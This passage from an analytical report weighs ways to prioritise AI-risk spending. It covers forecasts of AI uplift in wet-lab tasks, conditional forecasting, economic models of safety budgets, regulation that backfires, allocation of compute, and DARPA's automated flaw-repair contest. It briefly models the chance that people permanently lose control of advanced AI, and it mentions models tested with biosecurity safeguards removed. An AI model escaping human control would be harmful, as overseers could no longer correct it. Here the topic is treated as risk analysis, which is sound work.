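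A later survey of 77 forecasters suggests that opinion may not have moved that far. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a project that began in August 2025, months after o3's result. The median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1tn of damage. This is weak evidence because the two panels had different mixes of specialists, but it suggests that people's conditional forecasts may poorly predict what they will believe once the condition is met.

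The later survey was mainly meant to predict the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates the use of AI in biology. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use several language models from summer 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

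| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. All three groups expected AI to help, but the trial found no statistically significant difference between the AI and internet groups. Only about five people succeeded in the internet group and four in the AI group, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. The overall medians implied a 15-point gain, which is well outside that range.

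Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, but the change in the success rate matters more for judging AI than its level. The virologists came closer on the change. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. The differences between groups may be due to chance. When Parry and colleagues compared the superforecasters with the other two groups combined, neither difference was statistically significant, though the order of the three groups held in more than 75% of simulated resamples of the forecasters. Parry and colleagues say that a single, somewhat noisy result can't settle whether forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the subject.

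Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having learned the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best (ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts), it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The range of estimates also narrowed, which Parry and colleagues suggest was because forecasters had seen the trial results and each other's forecasts. Moving towards the group's median could bring forecasters into closer agreement without making them more accurate.

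Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, but overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. A trial with people is probably the better indicator of risk, and the forecasters' risk estimates did depend on what such a trial found. Their median estimate was 0.7% if a repeat found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. But they expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030.

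Those expectations make the forecast about safeguards less relevant to the near future, because it assumes that AI lets half of non-experts synthesise influenza. The trial tested different tasks, though most forecasters thought success at them would correlate strongly with success at making influenza. The institute's biorisk study also included a scenario in which AI helps only 10% of non-experts succeed, and the two measures together again brought the risk close to the baseline. Their benefit would be smaller in that scenario because AI would raise the risk by less.

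### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

A conditional forecast gives the chance of a harm in futures where some condition holds, such as a safeguard being in place. A funder needs to know how much adopting the safeguard would change that chance. A safeguard that lowers a risk can still be associated with a higher forecast, because governments tend to act when they are worried. Suppose a screening law would halve the risk of engineered epidemics, whether that risk turns out to be low or high. If governments are much more likely to pass the law when the risk is high, epidemics could be more likely in futures with the law than in futures without it.

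| | Low danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this level of danger | 50% | 50% |
| Yearly risk without the law | 0.2% | 2% |
| Yearly risk with the law | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance that the law passes | 10% | 90% |

If the law passes, the danger is probably high, and the yearly risk is 0.91% (10% × 0.1% + 90% × 1%). If it doesn't pass, the danger is probably low, and the risk is 0.38%. An accurate forecaster would therefore give a higher risk if the law passes than if it doesn't. A legislator who mistook this difference for the law's effect would vote against a law that halves the risk from 1.1% to 0.55%.

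The biorisk study avoids part of this problem, because participants assumed the same AI capability with and without the safeguards. But the safeguards could still be a sign of other changes that lower the risk. If every major economy has passed a screening law, their governments have probably also improved disease surveillance, and a forecaster might credit the law with the benefits of both. Question writers can limit this by stating why the measure exists, for instance that a legislature passed it by one vote for reasons unrelated to new evidence. They can also ask about a randomised trial, as in the Active Site study. Because people were assigned to groups at random, the difference between a forecaster's two predictions estimated the effect of AI.

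In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes making conditional forecasts a basis for regulation. A government agency or its contractor would run AI models as "evaluators" with access to the code, training records and research notes of every leading AI company. They would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one to twelve months if a company's current or planned work continued. A high enough estimate would trigger oversight, most naturally a pause in development. The pause would end once the estimated risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a set period.

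Abaluck wants each question to be as precise as a contract on a betting market. In his example, the evaluators assume that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. They estimate the chance that an incident to which the model substantially contributed will kill at least a million people by June 2029.

Such forecasts can give warning before a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, whereas rules that depend on that demonstration may take effect too late. But in Abaluck's own analysis, the best AI forecasters are about as accurate as the median member of the public and less accurate than superforecasters. He would require proof that the evaluators perform as well as human forecasters before a regulator relied on them.

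The proposal also makes its most important forecasts hard to check. If a high estimate leads to a pause in the company's work, nobody learns whether the estimate was right. Abaluck would test the evaluators on more frequent events, such as release dates, test scores and minor security incidents. Good results would be encouraging but wouldn't prove that the evaluators could judge the chance of a million deaths.

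Abaluck accepts that, in principle, a decision-maker needs to know how different regulations would change the risk, but he argues that such forecasts would depend heavily on the details of each rule. Conditional forecasts can show that some action is needed, he writes, but "they do not reveal the right action". A regulator using Abaluck's dashboard might know when to halt a company's work, but would still need another way to rank screening, licensing and stronger security. Asking the evaluators to compare releases with and without safeguards would not fully solve the problem, because a company that adds safeguards voluntarily is probably more careful in other ways too.

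### Finding questions worth forecasting

Earlier projects tried to work out which questions forecasters should answer. In 2023 Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, held a two-day workshop to look for the policies that would most reduce existential risk. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI advanced and how far companies and countries cooperated. Experts listed and ranked developments that would push the world towards each scenario. The organisers then matched about 20 of the most important developments to possible US policies or agreements between companies, and wrote questions about them.

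About 20 people took part, but on average only five or six answered each question, and Metaculus warned against treating the forecasts as authoritative. The questions also covered intermediate outcomes rather than harm. For policies on AI hardware, the forecasters compared estimates of 51% and 68% for the chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront in 2030. To rank those policies, a funder would also have to know how much each additional developer raises the risk. Metaculus acknowledged that hardware policies would have other important effects.

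In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events before 2100 would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. They wrote 75 questions based on the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of the risk would change if it did or didn't happen. The researchers combined these estimates into a version of the value of information that measures how far a person expects their belief to move.

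Thirteen of the new questions were compared with ten popular ones from forecasting platforms, and nine scored higher than all ten. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average. The top question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffective response, scored only 6.3% of the maximum, so its answer would leave most of the uncertainty in place. The ranking is tentative because it relies on eight forecasters' quick judgements about remote events.

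A question's score also doesn't measure how valuable a policy would be. The score depends partly on how likely the event is, so a very effective policy that almost nobody expects a government to adopt would score close to zero. The 0.13% score for a question about restrictions on computing power therefore doesn't show that restrictions would fail. Conditional trees are better suited to choosing what to monitor. For example, a government could agree in advance to reconsider its priorities if one of the study's events happened, such as an AI system freezing the assets of 1% of a country's people for more than a year.

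### Forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress

A safeguard's value also depends on how quickly AI advances. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of the institute's regular expert panel, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The survey includes a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The panel defined a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years.

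| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid ÷ slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | $46bn | $70bn | 1.5 |

Rapid progress raises the risk of catastrophe much more than it raises cybercrime losses, which could change a ranking. Suppose a dollar spent preventing catastrophe does as much good under slow progress as a dollar spent preventing cybercrime. If each measure removes the same share of its loss in both scenarios, the 2050 figures imply that the dollar spent preventing catastrophe does more than three times as much good as the other dollar under rapid progress. A funder would have to check whether the shares stay the same, because a safeguard designed for today's models may remove a smaller share of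 the risk from much stronger ones.

These differences aren't purely causal either. For 2026, the experts forecast losses of $25bn under slow progress and $31bn under rapid progress. Advances in 2029 can't cause thefts in 2026, so the experts presumably reasoned that if AI will reach such a high level by 2030, it must already be advancing faster. The institute says only that its scenarios "partially" identify the risk added by rapid progress.

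The panel considered less extreme harm far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would drive an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100bn of damage, while superforecasters gave 70% and members of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. A funder that focuses on extinction could therefore miss the harms the panel expects soonest.

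The basic measure of value also requires the chance that a safeguard goes ahead, and one survey question covered this. The median expert saw a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count as restricting an initial release because the models were already public. The question therefore doesn't cover every restriction a funder might care about.

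### Whether policy should rest on these probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on forecasts of extinction from AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, none of which works here. The first is to use records of similar past events, as insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the frequency of small impacts, but no comparable theory describes technology and politics. The third is personal judgement, but people's judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts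 and 0.38% among superforecasters.

Forecasters can exaggerate tiny risks and still score well under ordinary scoring rules, so a good record on other questions doesn't settle whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor compare two imaginary forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. Their scores differ only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%, and only slightly there. Under one common scoring rule, the average gap is around 0.0001 per question, while luck moves individual scores by about 0.3. Being confident which forecaster is better would take on the order of 100 million forecasts under that rule, and about a trillion under another common one.

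Forecasters may also be more likely to overestimate the risk than to underestimate it. People who fear AI are more likely to study it, and the first scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who wrongly forecasts 0%. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a problem of legitimacy as well as accuracy. A government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning open release of models, owes them reasons they can examine, which an unexplained probability does not provide.

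Forecasts about epidemics are somewhat better supported than forecasts about extinction, because researchers know how diseases spread and can run trials on parts of the problem, as Active Site did. But the objection that tiny probabilities are hard to test still applies. If the true yearly risk is 0.3%, there is a 97% chance of no such epidemic in ten years, and at 0.03% the chance is 99.7%, so ten years without one would barely help anyone choose between the two estimates.

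The writer Scott Alexander has defended giving probabilities to unique events, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him that the practice isn't wrong in principle. Righetti, writing about bioterrorism, argues that numbers help people see which premises they disagree on and weigh the costs of safeguards against their benefits. His model estimates how many people could make a virus, how many would try, how often an attempt would start an epidemic and how many people would die. Opponents can then challenge a particular step rather than the final estimate.

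Righetti estimates that AI able to coach people in both laboratory work and planning would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. His 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%, and the low end equals his central estimate for the risk without such AI. Eleven reviewers gave lower medians, 0.1% without such AI and 0.6% with it, also with wide ranges. The model's assumptions are visible, which partly meets the demand for explanation, but many of its inputs are still judgements.

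Another objection, from a reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom, and recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. That rule is reasonable for burdensome bans, but less convincing for a measure that imposes little burden and would help little if the risk is small but a great deal if it is large.

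A break-even calculation can make a forecast useful even to someone who doesn't much trust it. Righetti equates 12,000 expected deaths with about $100bn, or roughly $8.3m per death. Suppose a package of safeguards costs $1bn a year, and the epidemic it might prevent would kill 100,000 people. The package breaks even if it prevents 120 expected deaths a year, which requires cutting the yearly risk of the epidemic by 0.12 percentage points. The 0.85-point fall from the biorisk study could be seven times too large and the package would still be worth its cost, provided AI had made the danger as great as the study assumed. If there is only a one in ten chance of AI making the danger that great, and the package does nothing otherwise, the expected fall is 0.085 points and the package isn't worth its cost.

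Some rankings don't depend on the baseline risk. If screening removes 60% of the risk of an epidemic and better surveillance removes 30% for the same cost, screening is the better purchase whether the yearly risk is 1% or 0.01%. The ranking does depend on the baseline when a funder compares screening with a measure against payment fraud, where banks can count the losses each year.

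## Economic models of spending and regulation

A break-even calculation like Righetti's requires a monetary value for preventing one expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life and infer it from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10m to prevent one expected death. US government agencies use values of about $10m or more when they set safety policy.

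*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Jones (2025), applies this price to human extinction. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, each American faces a 1% chance of death, and avoiding that risk is worth 1% of $10m, or $100,000. That is more than annual GDP per person, about $85,000. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spreading the sum over 20 years gives $5,000 a year, which Jones rounds to 5% of GDP. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity during Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

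The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. A budget also depends on how much of the risk the money would remove, so in slides from August 2025 Jones calls the rough calculation "incomplete so far". His model relies on an assumption about how much of the risk spending would remove.

### How the model sets a budget

The model has one typical person, who divides an income between consumption and reducing the risk. This person chooses the spending, x, that maximises

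u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here y is income, u is the satisfaction that consumption brings, and δ(x) is the chance of extinction at the end of the period, which falls as spending rises. V is the value of life after that, and β reduces it because it lies in the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in safety:

u′(y − x) = −δ′(x) × βV

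Jones rearranges this condition so that each part has a plain meaning. If s is the share of income spent on safety, then

s ÷ (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so $10m is about 180 years at the average American's $56,000 a year. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. In a January 2025 draft, Jones called spending at least 1.8% of GDP "likely optimal". By March he had changed this to "could be optimal".

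For the full results he needs a curve linking spending to risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−αx)

The risk without any spending is δ₀, the share of it that money can remove is φ, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline case δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half, so no budget can bring the risk below 0.5%. Spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable part, lowering the total risk to 0.75%. Each further year's GDP removes half of the removable risk that remains. The danger arrives after ten years, and people spread their spending over that time.

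### Which assumptions drive the result

At the baseline values, the model's best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

| Case | Yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains | Removable risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% | 67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 44% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 80% |
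| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% | 33% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% | 15% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% | 87% |
| A life is worth $5m | 8.3% | 0.78% | 44% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% | 76% |
| Future people also count | 29.5% | 0.56% | 87% |

In the last row, Jones counts a future population as large as the present one.

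The size of the budget is a poor guide to how much the spending reduces risk. The budget is smaller than the baseline both when spending is less effective, because the money achieves little, and when it is more effective, because less is needed. Spending 7.2% of GDP a year on weak measures cuts the risk by only 0.07 percentage points, while spending 12.5% a year on strong ones cuts it by 0.43 points.

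If effectiveness falls far enough, the best budget is zero. By Jones's simple test, this happens when effectiveness × years × willingness to pay is below 1. Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, and willingness to pay is what removing all of that risk would be worth, in years of GDP. At baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It falls to 0.6 if measures are one fifth as effective or if the removable share of the risk is one fifth as large. In the full model, spending stops being worthwhile when a year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk.

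Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0% to 99%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. These percentages depend on the ranges. Drawing the last input evenly from 0% to 99% assumes, without evidence, that spending a year's GDP is as likely to remove about 90% of the removable risk as about 10%. If low values were considered more likely, the best budget would be zero more often.

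### Adding up the cost over ten years

The model's recommended baseline budget conflicts with the rough calculation. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP, or about $134,000 per American, and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10m a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. The rough calculation valued removing the entire 1% risk at $100,000 per person, so the recommended spending exceeds the value of removing all of the risk, though it removes only a third.

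The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The risk curve shows the effect of ten years of spending, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption, but the condition for the best budget counts only one year of lost consumption as the cost. Counting all ten years means dividing the value of life by ten. In the baseline case, the first dollar then buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero. It is also zero in every other row of the table except the last, where spending a few per cent of GDP would still be justified. The same correction reduces the 1.8% from the rearranged condition to 0.18% a year.

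This doesn't make spending on AI safety a waste, because the correction adds no evidence for the assumed effectiveness. A programme costing $100bn a year, which Jones calls straightforward to justify in his slides, would cost each American about $2,900 over ten years. It would break even if it lowered the risk by 0.03 percentage points. On the baseline curve it would lower the risk by only about 0.01 points, so it would have to be roughly two and a half times as effective as Jones assumes. It might be, because the first $100bn may buy much better opportunities than the average dollar of a year's GDP.

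Doubling today's spending on AI risk would require much weaker evidence than spending 1% of GDP, which Gilson (2026), in an interview article for Stanford's business school, puts at more than $310bn a year. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 *New York Times* article, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100m in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI. If Americans alone had paid that, it would have cost them about 30 cents each, and cutting the risk by three chances in 100 million would have justified it. Doubling such a small budget could be good value even if effectiveness were far below the baseline.

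### Objections to the inputs

It is hard to estimate how effective spending on AI risk would be because it isn't clear what the money would buy. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, contrasts AI with Covid-19, where the costs of the response were well defined. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, draws a similar contrast with asteroids. NASA successfully tested a way to deflect them on a harmless asteroid in 2022, whereas the technology for reducing AI risk is less developed and less well defined.

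Jones responds to this uncertainty by varying the input and by stating when the answer is zero. He told Gilson that he couldn't say exactly what the correct budget was, but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now." The correction above weakens this modest claim less than it weakens the figures of 8% and 15.8%.

Other objections concern the price of $10m a life. It is inferred from people's choices about small risks, and it can't apply to risks of every size. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death usually can't pay $10m to avoid certain death. The model partly allows for this, since each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. But it also treats extinction as the sum of everyone's separate deaths. Lashkari questions this, and adds that a catastrophe might not kill anyone, for example if AI concentrated political and economic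 power among a few people.

Chevalier compares the $10m with what the United States has paid to avoid extinction. She estimates that American asteroid defence cost $3bn, a deliberately generous figure, and cut the ten-year risk of losing the US population by 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million people, that prevents about 4,100 expected deaths at roughly $0.75m each. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5m rather than $10m, since people would have fewer years left when the danger arrived.

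Chevalier considers that the gap could mean people care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or that they are bad at judging tiny probabilities. She accepts that Jones's figures may still describe what a society ought to spend if it values extinction as a sum of lives. She also points to free-riding, since a country that pays for AI safety protects the whole world and others may wait for it to pay. Asteroid spending follows the same pattern, with few countries outside the United States and Europe contributing meaningfully.

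Jones defends his $10m price in two ways. Halving it to $5m still gives 8.3% of GDP in his model, though that result has the same problem with units. He also considers $10m conservative, because it leaves out future generations and any benefits of AI such as longer lives. These defences address whether the price is too high, but they don't settle whether a price inferred from small personal risks is suitable for the loss of everyone.

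### Why a budget is not a ranking

The model combines all safety spending, including computer security, research on controlling AI, and treaty negotiations, into one variable, x, with a single curve for how spending reduces risk. DT Next notes that Jones doesn't suggest how to spend so much money, and Jones ends his slides by asking which strategies would be effective.

Suppose two programmes each cost $100bn a year for ten years, or $2,900 per American. One lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points, which is worth $5,000 per American, and the other lowers it by 0.01 points, which is worth $1,000. Only the first is worth its cost. Users can't learn from the model which programme is which, because they have to supply the two risk reductions themselves. The pair would look acceptable if assessed together, with a combined worth of $6,000 and a cost of $5,900, even though the second programme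 costs almost three times what it is worth.

The model also leaves out the option of not building advanced AI, since Jones assumes that companies will develop it in any case. *The Economics of p(doom)* summarises a 2025 model by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner in which the typical person also spends very large sums on safety, but in some cases would rather not develop transformative AI at all. An analyst comparing safety research with a ban would need a model that includes both.

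### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

Regulation adds another difficulty, because companies change their behaviour in response to a rule. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others do. Their game has a regulator, a developer of a general-purpose model, and a specialist that adapts the model for a particular use, such as hospital triage. It proceeds in this order:

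1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and brings it to some level of safety.
4. The specialist adapts it and can add more safety.
5. Customers pay for the finished product, and the companies divide the money.

If either company walks away, neither earns anything. In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters, and revenue rises in proportion to it. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so adding 0.5 costs four times as much as adding 0.25. The table applies Laufer and colleagues' formulas to two companies that equally share total revenue of 1 for each unit of safety.

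| Minimum safety | Developer's model | Finished product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 and the product's safety reaches 0.5. Requiring the specialist to reach at least 0.4 reduces safety by a fifth, even though the unregulated product already exceeds that minimum. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 even if the model arrives with no safety at all, so it stops investing, saves the cost and still collects half the revenue. The specialist then does just enough to comply.

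With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever each company gets a share of the revenue, some minimum below the voluntary level makes the product less safe. The range of harmful minimums is narrower when the specialist keeps more of the revenue. A minimum at or above the voluntary level can't backfire in this version of the game.

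A strict rule for the specialist alone raises safety to 1, but it leaves the specialist with no profit, so any extra cost would make it withdraw. Adding a minimum of 0.5 for the developer gives the same safety and leaves both companies better off than with no rules. They wouldn't reach this outcome by themselves, because if the developer voluntarily raised safety to 0.5, the specialist would add only 0.25, and the developer's profit would fall from 0.19 to 0.125. A rule on both companies lets each rely on the other to invest, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

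A minimum safety level for specialists can raise or lower safety, depending on whether the developer must also meet one. In a larger example, Laufer and colleagues include performance as well as safety, and have three specialists adapt one model. A minimum of 1.2 for the specialists lowers the safety of two of the three products, and total safety falls. When the developer must also meet a minimum of 0.8, the rule for specialists makes the least safe product safer and no longer backfires.

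A funder scoring rules one at a time would give the specialist rule a negative score and reject it, although it is useful alongside the other rule. The DNA screening tool and the law requiring suppliers to use it were each worth little alone, but here the rest of the portfolio determines whether the rule helps or harms. A funder who assumed that companies would carry on as before would also wrongly score the minimum of 0.4 as having no effect.

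The game doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice. It has only one general developer, so a specialist can't switch to a safer supplier. It also assumes that companies always comply or leave the market, and that customers pay more for safer products. A rule can backfire only if the developer already invests in safety, since otherwise it has nothing to cut. A regulator considering a rule for hospital AI could therefore check how much the hospitals' suppliers rely on safety work by the underlying model's developer, and whether contracts or another rule would stop the developer from withdrawing it.

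### Dividing computing power between safety and capabilities

Lashkari also doubts that safety spending can be separated from AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how companies build AI. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models this connection using a leading AI company that divides its computing power (compute) among research that makes AI more capable, research that makes it safer, and services for customers. If a regulator wants more compute to go to safety research, the company has to take it from one of the other two uses.

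Gan starts with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, AI goes from automating programming to surpassing top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tests 25%. The regulator tries to minimise this chance within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received in those 18 months, and no advance in capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

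Taking compute from customers keeps capabilities on schedule. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time to learn before each advance. But the company also spends longer at each dangerous stage, and customers wait longer for the finished AI. A company that halved its capability research would finish about four months late.

The table compares how much danger each source removes per unit of service that customers lose, where danger means cumulative hazard, the sum of the risk over the whole period. Which source removes more depends largely on what happens to the research compute once the most advanced AI is complete. If all of it can serve customers, their share of compute will rise to 95%, so they lose a lot of service from a delay. If none of it can, their share stays at 45% and they lose less.

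| Customers' share after completion | Danger removed if customers give up compute | Danger removed if capability research does | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

The two sources are equally good when customers end up with 63.5%. In the baseline case, with all the research compute going to customers afterwards, taking compute from customers and using more of it for safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Early work is worth more because its findings protect against all later danger. This plan comes within one percentage point of the best plan Gan tested that also slows capability research.

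The answer depends on assumptions that are hard to check. If customers can lose 34.5% of their services instead of 11.5%, capability research becomes the better source of further safety compute, whatever happens after completion. It is also the better source if it starts with more than about 64% of compute. Gan reports that at least 73% of the compute spending in one leading company's 2026 accounts was for something other than serving paying customers. On those figures, the regulator should take compute from capability research, which is the opposite of the baseline answer.

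The size of the benefit again depends on how effective safety work is. Gan sets this by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the 75% chance to 40%. The 40% figure comes from the AI Futures Project, and Gan acknowledges that treating it as the result of such a pause is a modelling choice. If safety research were a tenth as productive, slowing capability research would reduce the danger less than taking the same compute from customers, because the longer exposure would outweigh the extra learning. Gan describes the results as conditional on these judgements, not as estimates of the real risk.

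The model covers a single company, and its 12-month limit represents rivals who might overtake that company. It also assumes that the regulator can see and control how the company uses its compute. A cloud provider can feasibly distinguish customer services from model training, but distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder, and some work counts as both. A company could meet a 15% safety quota by relabelling existing projects. Because the model treats all safety research as one activity, Gan can compare ways of funding it but not which projects should receive the compute.

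## Trials that measure whether an intervention works

Jones and Gan both had to guess how much safety work reduces risk, but a trial can measure this. Active Site's laboratory trial measured a hazard by randomly assigning people to groups, and the same method can measure how well a safeguard works. In another kind of test, researchers plant a known number of faults in software and count how many a tool finds or repairs. This test has no comparison group, but it gives a success rate, which can't be calculated for ordinary software because nobody knows how many flaws it contains.

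### A contest to repair planted flaws

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to develop AI systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. The contest used open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. Much critical infrastructure depends on such software. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final of August 2025. Seven of 42 teams had qualified, and their systems worked unaided for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

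The organisers planted 63 flaws, most of them modelled on past ones, in copies of real programs. The 48 scored tasks came from 24 software projects. In some tasks a flaw could be anywhere in the program, while in others it was in a recent change. A system earned points for an input that triggered a flaw, and more points for a patch (a code change) that removed the flaw without breaking the program. Late submissions earned less, and frequent errors reduced a team's total.

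DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, which used different flaws, they found 37% and repaired 25%.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, with patches for 11, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with patches for 12. Outside engineers checked the findings before anyone reported them to the software's maintainers. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that the engineers reproduced 27 issues. Some were not security problems under the project's own rules, and maintainers had already fixed others.

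A system could score low even if it was good at repairing code. One program took up about a terabyte of disk space once prepared for testing, which may have crashed two of the leading systems. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a team running ordinary techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. The contest therefore measured how well whole systems coped with realistic conditions. Such a result is more useful to a funder than a laboratory score, but harder to attribute to any one technique.

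### What a repair costs

DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. Carney's slides for the awards ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, define this as the cost of any successful submission, including one that only proves a flaw exists, so it isn't the cost of a repair. Carney puts total spending on computing and language models at $359,000. That is about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws repaired, or $6,600 per repair if the 11 patches for real flaws are included.

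The teams differed widely. Each cost per correct patch in this table is a team's spending divided by its number of correct patches, using figures from Zhang and colleagues.

| Team | Spending | Correct patches | Wrong patches | Cost per correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $103,300 | 31 | 6 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | $39,600 | 19 | 5 | $2,100 |
| Theori | $31,800 | 20 | 43 | $1,600 |
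| Fuzzing Brain | $75,400 | 14 | 46 | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | $57,800 | 11 | 0 | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $39,800 | 3 | 1 | $13,300 |
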